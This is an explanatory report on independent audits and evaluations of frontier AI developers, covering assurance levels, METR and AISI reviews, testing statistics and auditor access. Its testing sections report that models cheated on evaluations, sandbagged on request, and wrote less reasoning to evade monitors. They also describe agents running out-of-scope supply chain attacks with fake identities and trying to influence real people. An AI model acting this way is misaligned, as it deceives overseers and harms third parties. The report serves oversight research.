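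Interviews can reveal habits that nobody has written down. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they haven't raised with senior managers. But employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, doubt that anything will change, or stand to make money from the release. Private interviews and anonymous surveys reduce this problem, and an auditor can check what one person says against the records and other people's accounts.

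### Security and models used only inside the company

Specialist firms often carry out the security checks, for instance by trying to break into the company's systems. The lead auditor still needs to see their results, or both teams could miss a weakness. Thieves have already stolen AI research from at least two frontier companies, according to Brundage and colleagues.

For internal models, the auditor needs a list of every model in use or in training that shows what each can access and how staff monitor it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the broadest attempt so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot, which examined the AI agents they used internally. METR had access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that these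 agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. METR was judging what the agents could have done, based on only four weeks in which the models and safeguards may have been changing.

### Draft findings and the final report

Before finishing, the auditor shows the company a draft. The company can correct factual errors, supply evidence the auditor missed and dispute the preliminary conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to document the company's responses, to prevent this step from becoming a negotiation over the result. If the two sides still disagree, they can go to arbitration.

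The company can also use this time to fix problems, but the auditor then has to test the fixes. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability they found in its production safeguards. The two groups said they had not verified this, CNA reports.

The final report gives the scope, anything the auditor left out and why, the assurance level, the conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning and the recommended changes. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, the board and relevant executives would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

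### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit. The levels measure confidence in the audit's conclusion, so an auditor could reach a high level and still conclude that a company's precautions are very poor. In the table, black-box access covers only a model's inputs and outputs, grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access covers everything, including the weights.

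| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Auditor's own tests; brief attacks on safeguards; document review; key interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; hidden models; deliberate concealment |
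| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box; sample logs, computing records, incident records, staff across departments | Repeats some of the developer's tests; longer attacks; compares policy with practice | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; basic security failures | Problems outside the sample; undeclared training runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box; any system, process or decision | Continuous monitoring; reviews major decisions as they happen | Most concealment; major undeclared training runs; serious misstatements | Deception that corrupts the monitoring or involves several parties; compromised hardware supply |
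| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | White-box; tamper-evident records; physical sites | Several independent teams; surprise inspections; hardware checks | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought auditors could already work at AAL-1 and might manage AAL-2 by mid-year. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time.

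The biggest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3, when auditors begin looking for deliberate deception rather than mainly for carelessness. A careless company leaves mistakes in its files, and an auditor has a fair chance of finding them by sampling. If five of a company's 50 release records are faulty, a random sample of ten has about a 69 per cent chance of including at least one. But if the company removes those five records before the auditor arrives, no sample of the remaining files will include them, however large it is.

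To catch a company that is hiding things, an auditor needs evidence that the company can't easily control, such as tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. The auditor can also compare the company's computing power with the work it has declared. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it.

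### A worked example

Norwood, an invented developer, promises in its safety framework "no release until the biological-misuse safeguards pass their tests". Its safeguard is a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and it passes if it blocks at least 990 of 1,000. On 2 June the filter blocks 994. Norwood's release committee approves the model on 5 June, and the company releases it to the public on 10 June.

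Before looking at any evidence, the auditor has to decide what the promise means, including whether a preview for some customers in May would count as a release. The auditor also checks that Norwood set the pass mark before it saw the score. In this case, Norwood gave no preview and set the pass mark first.

At AAL-1, the auditor reads the framework, the test report and a signed statement that the tests were complete. It interviews the head of safety about the approval process. It then sends 300 dangerous requests of its own, and the filter blocks 291, or 97 per cent. This is below Norwood's pass mark, but the auditor's requests may have been harder. A test report dated after 10 June would have refuted the claim, as would a filter that blocked almost nothing. The auditor finds neither, and reports that it has no clear evidence of a broken promise. It has relied on Norwood's word that the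 system tested was the one released to the public.

At AAL-2, the auditor gets the original test and repeats 500 of the 1,000 requests, chosen at random, on the released system. This time 15 get through. Only six got through in the whole June test, so an unlucky sample can't explain the difference, and something has probably changed. The engineering logs show that on 8 June, after the committee's approval, an engineer loosened the filter because it was refusing too many harmless questions from biology students. In an interview, the engineer says nobody thought such a small change needed a new test.

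The promise was broken because the released system had never passed the test. The auditor would have confirmed that the promise had been kept if repeating the test had given the original result, the version numbers had matched, and separate interviews had supported the written record.

An AAL-2 audit was enough to reveal Norwood's carelessness. But if managers had known about the change, deleted the log entry and given the auditor the old filter to test, the repeated test would have matched the June report. The auditor might have noticed the switch by comparing the test system with the public one, but AAL-2 auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

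### When a conclusion expires

An audit conclusion applies to a particular model with particular settings. Further training can give the model new abilities or weaken its refusals, and a new tool can let it cause harm with knowledge that was previously harmless. Brundage and colleagues want each certification to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changes. There is no agreement yet on how big a change must be to affect the certification.

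Google's February 2026 update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode shows how hard this can be to settle. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that the new version scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework promises evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A Google spokesperson, asked whether the company had published new risk evaluations, replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model. That answer makes sense if the promise covers the underlying model, but much less if it covers what users can do with the product. An auditor would have needed to agree on a definition with Google before the update.

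Different parts of an audit need different timetables. Brundage and colleagues suggest a thorough review once or twice a year for things that change slowly, such as the company's safety culture and how it makes decisions. A new model, a major training run or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Automated monitoring would cover whatever can change from day to day, such as the model's behaviour and settings.

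At Norwood's annual review, auditors would check whether the release committee has ever stopped a release. A new model would trigger fresh biology tests. Automated monitoring could have raised an alert on 8 June, two days before the public received the untested filter. The Illinois law requires only the yearly audit, which might not have found the problem for months.

### Published reviews of frontier developers

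By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati technology company G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of whether they followed their safety frameworks, according to Homewood and colleagues. The best-documented reviews since then have been narrower, assessing one safeguard or a company's argument about one kind of risk rather than compliance with each promise in the framework. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits.

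In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's original review concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support this claim, though the risk could still have been low. METR also published an updated version, with an appendix explaining the differences.

The OpenAI pilot ran from 21 July to 11 August and examined the company's internal system for monitoring AI agents. The reviewers found several new vulnerabilities, some of which could have let agents avoid monitoring. OpenAI received a private 61-page report.

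METR returned to Anthropic for a much deeper assessment that autumn. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks, between mid-August and late October, and that METR interviewed staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself.

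METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published at the same time, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The second conclusion is closer to a compliance finding, because a framework's thresholds determine when the company has to act.

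According to KSL, METR also found that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two, but its central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. An auditor who had read only the public report could not have found this discrepancy.

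However, outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to speed up too.

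## How auditors test the model itself

An auditor can learn from company records whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but has to run the model to learn what it can do. METR and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, carried out some of the best-documented outside tests of 2026. An auditor under the Illinois law would probably use similar methods.

### From a feared harm to a finding

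A test begins with a particular harm, such as a criminal using a model to break into a company's network. An auditor can't attack a real company to test the model, so it builds a task that stands in for the attack. AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small and weakly defended network. The newer Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted way in, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. In Zero Energy, the model starts with a network connection but no login details, and has to gain administrator control of the research department's computers.

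How much a test reveals about a harm depends on how closely the task resembles it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Zero Energy had automated security software but no staff watching for intruders, no cloud services and no real users. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Success in Zero Energy therefore shows that a model can work its way through a carefully built network that nobody is watching, but not whether a security team would have caught it.

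Next, the auditor tries to bring out the model's full ability, a process evaluators call elicitation. The auditor gives the model software tools, a program that lets it run commands and read the results, and a large computing budget. The auditor also switches off the filters that block dangerous requests. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), AISI found that the Anthropic model's results kept improving as its budget rose to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes).

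Time limits also affect test results. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes for its fastest success in Zero Energy and about 15 hours for a typical one, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If AISI had stopped every run after five hours, it would have recorded no successes for that model. AISI describes its results as the models' minimum capabilities because an attacker with more time, better tools or human help might do better.

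The auditor then scores the runs and compares the results with a threshold in the developer's safety framework. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability "Critical" if the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. No test score corresponds exactly to that description, so someone has to judge whether the model meets it.

The evidence on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows why this is difficult. OpenAI reported that Astra got a perfect score on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Because some of the material might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular, an outside security company, tested both models on real software and reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*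 that Astra found several previously unknown flaws. However, most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the hardest group.

OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out critical capabilities, and it later classified Astra as Critical. A developer whose framework required proof of danger, rather than just a failure to rule it out, might have reached the opposite conclusion from the same scores. An auditor therefore needs to know which rule the developer promised to follow.

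### Ability, safeguards and behaviour

The tests described so far measure ability. When run with the safeguards off, they show what a model could do for someone who stole it or got past its safeguards. A safeguard test leaves the safeguards on and measures how hard it is to get dangerous help. A behaviour test looks at what the model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm, since a very capable, well-guarded model can still break rules when a task becomes difficult.

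The number of attempts matters in a safeguard test because real attackers can keep trying. If a filter stops 99 per cent of attacks, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Auditors therefore often report how much effort an attack took. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published by Britain's technology ministry in 2025, says the time the institute needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours, though every system it tested was still vulnerable.

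A safeguard can also fail when an attacker combines several weaknesses. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer. CAISI at first thought attackers couldn't use them, but according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An auditor who tested the software and the model separately would probably have missed the attack.

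Behaviour tests often put a forbidden shortcut in front of the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes giving the company's models extremely hard hacking problems and placing an easier target nearby, outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4 per cent of runs at the highest reasoning setting, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

### How many runs are enough

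A result of zero failures doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. Suppose a model fails with probability p each time, and the runs are independent of one another. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, statisticians set this chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. If customers used the model a million times in similar situations, it could fail 10,000 times. To lower that upper limit to one failure in 10,000 runs, the auditor would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

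The same caution applies to a test with a few failures. In the earlier Norwood example, the filter let through six of 1,000 dangerous requests, a measured failure rate of 0.6 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result) runs from about 0.2 to 1.3 per cent. The filter passed, but its true failure rate could have been above the 1 per cent limit for passing.

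Tests of long tasks usually have far fewer runs because each one is slow and expensive. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports that a later version completed it in 6 of 10. The apparent doubling could be due to chance, because the 95 per cent intervals for the two success rates, roughly 7 to 65 per cent and 26 to 88 per cent, overlap a great deal. If both versions really succeeded 45 per cent of the time, about a quarter of such comparisons would still show a gap of at least three runs.

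This uncertainty doesn't matter if an auditor only wants to show that a model can complete the attack. One success is enough to show that, and an attacker may need only one. The uncertainty matters much more if the auditor wants to say that one version is more dangerous than another, or that a model almost never succeeds.

A small sample can also be convincing if the result is lopsided. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that, in Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 runs put the true success rate above about 78 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, but only for this network and these starting conditions.

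All these calculations assume that the runs are independent, which they may not be. In July 2026, AISI found 19 actions beyond the permitted scope in 122 cyber test runs. They came from only 10 runs, and AISI traced most of them to one sustained effort by a single agent. Treating them as 19 separate failures would exaggerate how often agents break the rules. An auditor can make the opposite mistake by running one harmless prompt 300 times and claiming to have tested 300 situations.

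### When the scoring rule decides the result

An auditor also has to decide what counts as a success. METR gives models more than 100 software tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR uses the results to estimate a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

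When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three different rules:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
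| Leave out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

None of these rules is clearly right. If METR counts cheating as failure, it may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly but found a quicker way. If it counts cheating as success, it credits the model with programming work it skipped. Leaving those runs out removes the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most useful for measuring a very capable model. An auditor can at least choose its main rule before seeing the scores and also publish the results under the others, as METR did.

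METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and didn't reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. That conclusion may well be right, but besides the long-term trend in AI progress, METR relied on other test scores that OpenAI itself had supplied.

Cheating affects other tests too. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model tested tried to cheat in some cyber tasks. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. These are minimum rates because AISI's automated monitor can miss cases. AISI staff also read the transcripts before publishing ability scores, which slows the work down. When a set-up error made one task impossible, the model ran code on an outside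 internet service to try to reach AISI's testing system.

### GPT-6 Astra outside its assigned scope

In September 2026, AISI published a behaviour test based on real incidents in which AI agents had attacked software outside their assignments. It measured how often a model would carry out a supply chain attack, slipping harmful code into software that other people install. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In some runs, Astra invented fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

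AISI had designed the conditions to make such behaviour likely. It gave the model a difficult hacking task, told it that earlier attempts had failed, and made it look as if internet access had been left on by accident. It also switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Other AI models simulated the responses to everything Astra did, so it never reached a real network or person. Astra often requested permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

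The wording of the instructions made a large difference. OpenAI's system card, published earlier that month, gives lower figures from AISI's testing. Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Two failures in 500 runs are consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.4 per cent. The 29.2 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use, but it shows that the model could attack out-of-scope targets under pressure.

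This result also conflicts with OpenAI's own test, in which Astra never attacked the forbidden target and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in more than half of its runs. Both tests combined a hard hacking task with a tempting target outside the assignment, but the two models ranked in opposite order. OpenAI had warned that its result provided limited evidence about other tasks. An auditor who only repeated OpenAI's test would have found no attacks by Astra and missed the problem.

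### Models that recognise a test

Some diesel cars were built to run more cleanly in emissions tests than on the road. An AI model could mislead an auditor in a similar way if it recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. It might follow rules more carefully than usual, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is the most serious objection to testing because repeating the test doesn't solve it. If the model underperforms every time, the auditor will still underestimate its abilities.

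By 2025, researchers had found that frontier models could often tell a test from ordinary use. In 2026, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, measured how often the written reasoning of OpenAI's models mentioned being tested. Forkast reported that this happened in about a sixth of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a later set of tests, it happened in about half of runs for GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo tested Astra for only three days and concluded that, given the short time and the model's high awareness of being tested, the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

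Evidence that a model noticed a test doesn't prove that it changed its behaviour as a result. The evidence on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is also mostly about what models can do when told to. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on request and avoid monitors designed to catch this, but that doesn't show that Astra does so without being asked.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered whether AISI's September test was a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in it. If Astra attacked only because it knew nobody was at risk, the test is weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world.

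However, a model can be wrong about this. AISI's test runs in July used the live internet, and some of the agents' unsanctioned actions targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 set up an account and tried to influence the maintainer of a real software project. The attempts failed. AISI wrote in its technical report, quoted by Willison, that it was unsure how far the model recognised that the people were real. AISI hadn't told the agents how they could and could not use the internet, and it considers this a possible contributing cause, according to OpenAI.

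### How auditors respond

One response is to make tests harder to distinguish from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of coding agents and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new final step, while another AI model simulated the tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. Behaviour this rare would probably not have appeared in a test of a few hundred runs.

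Astra still showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6 per cent of the replayed tasks, compared with less than 1 per cent in the original work. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. Test awareness is therefore less likely to explain the difference, although a model could recognise a test without writing that down. An outside auditor could repeat the exercise only if the developer shared its private records of staff use.

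Auditors can also write new tests after training has finished, so the model can't have been trained on them, or build tests from real incidents. AISI thinks it can greatly expand its use of incident-based tests, but notes that past incidents won't reveal kinds of failure that haven't happened yet.

An auditor can check for sandbagging by raising the computing budget, trying different instructions, or briefly training the model on the task to see whether its score jumps. The auditor can also look for odd patterns, such as solving hard problems but failing easier ones of the same type. These checks make it harder for a model to hide an ability, but they can't prove that it isn't hiding one. In 2025, AISI ran an exercise comparing ten methods of detecting sandbagging, including some that examine a model's internal workings.

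### The limits of written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. Auditors read it for signs that a model recognized that it was being tested, planned to cheat or deliberately underperformed. It is useful evidence, and most measurements of evaluation awareness depend on it, but it isn't a complete record of how the model reached its decision.

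AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Sometimes a model's reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action anyway. When asked afterwards, models didn't reliably disclose the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

Written reasoning also became less informative with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported that Astra could complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning than earlier models could. In one test, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning could lead it to write much less, which occasionally let it escape detection. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide a chain of reasoning inside ordinary text, which suggests that it still has to write out its reasoning for the hardest tasks. Even so, OpenAI said that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

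Auditors can also monitor a model's actions, which works for obvious damage such as deleted files. It works less well for sandbagging, because a deliberate mistake can look exactly like an accidental one.

METR found some reassurance in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. It reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring caught this cheating, the monitoring would probably catch more dangerous behaviour too. METR would be more worried by a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might just be better at avoiding detection. METR says that tests before release can't distinguish this from a real improvement in behaviour, and that an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems to do so.

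## How much access, data and computing power an auditor needs

Developers are reluctant to give auditors the deep access that METR wants, and researchers disagree about how much of that access an audit needs. An auditor also needs data (test questions to put to the model, or records of what it has done) and enough computing power to analyse the results.

### What each kind of access allows

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. After the last layer, the model scores every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities and picks one.

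Black-box access covers only a model's inputs and outputs, but it can still be extensive. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts access as black-box even if the auditor can read the model's written reasoning, switch off its filters and test a version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. AISI's cyber range tests need no more access than this.

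Grey-box access might also show the auditor the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of starting its answer to a dangerous request with "Sure" rather than a refusal. A black-box auditor who asked 100 times could easily be off by nine percentage points when estimating that chance. A grey-box auditor could ask once and read the 30 per cent directly, but would still have to check whether the rest of the answer was dangerous.

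White-box access also includes the gradients, which show how a small change to any number inside the model would change its output. An auditor can use gradients to search systematically for an input that defeats the safeguards. The auditor can also alter the activations, or retrain the model to see whether a suppressed ability comes back.

### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

The current debate goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). At the time, as far as the public knew, developers of the leading closed models had given outside auditors little more than black-box access.

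Their main argument is that an auditor who asks a limited number of questions can show that a failure exists by producing it, but can't show that no failure exists, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. For example, a model may have a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger is very unlikely to type it by chance.

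White-box access partly overcomes the limits of judging a model only by its answers. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare the answers given to conservatives and liberals. White-box access also lets it check whether the model's activations encode which group the user belongs to. If they don't, the model has no basis for this kind of flattery, which is stronger evidence against it than any number of neutral answers.

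With black-box access, an auditor also may not know whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. The difference matters if someone steals the weights without the filter. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have access to the training data, source code, documentation and results of the company's own tests, which they call outside-the-box access. These let an auditor trace a problem to the decision that caused it and avoid repeating work.

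Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, give more weight to the benefits of black-box access. They consider it the minimum for an informative audit and say its results show how the system would behave in practice. It also works on any kind of model and carries fewer risks for the developer. The two positions are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. They differ more over when an auditor should insist on further access, which Cen and Alur leave open.

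The case for white-box access also depends on tools that are still immature. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting activations are imperfect and that nobody has thoroughly analyzed a large model. Some black-box attacks on language models work about as well as white-box ones. An auditor can also develop an attack on an openly available model and then try it on a closed one. This approach has produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

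### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three things an auditor might receive: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three access levels. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels are a separate scale that describes how much readers can trust an audit's conclusion.

| Access level | Model access | Examples of information | Working days | When it might be suitable |
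|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | The developer's standing instructions to the model; topics left out of the training data; safeguards in use | At least 20 | Minor update or low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box | AL1 information, plus detailed methods behind the company's own tests | At least 20 | Large jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | AL2 information, plus full internal test reports and the make-up of the training data | More than 20 | Release depends on the results, or secure tools make access safe |

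The levels are meant to clarify the EU code of practice, which says external evaluators should have "appropriate" access but doesn't define that term closely. Charnock and colleagues interpret the code to mean that signatories should provide at least AL1, and they think developers could already offer AL2 without serious security risks. Their interpretation is open to dispute. They also based the levels on published information, so companies may privately give evaluators more or less access than that information suggests.

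The code treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Companies have often given much less time. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. In a short test, an auditor can run existing questions and find obvious problems, but rarely has time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. A longer period can delay the release, and the developer may change the model in the meantime.

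The boundaries between the levels are not settled either. Casper and colleagues treat retraining a model as a white-box technique, but Charnock and colleagues allow auditors to retrain it on their own examples under grey-box access. If an audit report describes the access only as "grey-box", readers can't tell whether the auditors were able to retrain the model.

Charnock and colleagues think that more of one resource can partly make up for less of another. For example, an auditor with little time could use token probabilities to get a precise result from fewer runs. But they conclude that the kinds of access "do not appear to be substitutable", because a backdoor may be very hard to find from outputs alone, even for an auditor with the full training data.

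### Measuring the trade-offs

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho tested whether access, data and computing power can substitute for one another. They simulated each auditor with a small neural network called a probe, which they trained on cases with known answers. They then measured how well it judged new cases. Cen also co-wrote the 2024 paper on black-box access.

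They varied how much of the target model the probe could see (access), how many queries it could use (data), and how many adjustable numbers the probe itself contained (computing power). For each combination, they recorded the best score any probe achieved:

P(access, data, computing power) = best audit score with those resources

Two resources can replace each other if an auditor can use more of one and less of the other and still get the same P. Goyal and colleagues looked for such substitutions in three audit tasks.

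**Measuring unfairness.** The first task was to estimate a model's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. If a model gives one group an average score of 0.60 and the other 0.45, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers (models that sort cases into two categories) with different gaps, and gave the probe 4 to 100 queries for each estimate.

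Data and computing power mattered most. With a fairly large probe, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, and enlarging the probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Seeing more of the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the fairness gap is a property of the model's outputs, which a black-box auditor already sees.

**Catching a dishonest developer.** In the second task, a developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the prediction without looking suspicious. The researchers used 1,500 small classifiers. They scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

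A probe that saw only the prediction scored about 0.5, regardless of how many queries or how much computing power it had. On average, seeing the model's raw score added 0.08, seeing the layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and seeing the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. Full access brought the average to roughly 0.69, which is still far from reliable. Using more than about 100 queries per model made little difference.

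**Detecting lies.** The third task used four real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. In some transcripts the model had instructions to deceive the user about whether a statement was true, and in others it had instructions to answer truthfully. A separate probe for each model had to identify the lies. It learned from between 100 and 3,000 transcripts. The average scores show how access and data interacted:

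| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor without internal access needed 30 times as many transcripts to do almost as well as one with access to a single layer. Each further layer raised the score by 0.01 or less, and a probe 25 times as large raised it by at most 0.035. These figures are averages, and results differed widely between models. Probes that used only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so an access rule based on tests of one model could be wrong for another.

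The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they weren't trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions, the scores for Llama and Mistral were no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts often made these results worse, probably because the probe learned features specific to the lies in its training set.

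### How far one resource can replace another

Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and computing power can sometimes substitute for one another, so companies and auditors can negotiate. For example, a company that won't reveal a model's activations might offer many more queries instead. Their results support this when the outputs contain the information the auditor needs. In the second task, the prediction alone contained no sign of the manipulation, so extra queries did not help. This is consistent with Charnock and colleagues' point about backdoors.

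Their figures are a poor basis for setting access rules for frontier models. The classifiers in the first two tasks took five numbers as input and learned from artificial data. The language models did only one task, with ready-made transcripts. The probes also learned from labelled examples, but an auditor doesn't start with a few thousand correctly labelled examples of a company's lies.

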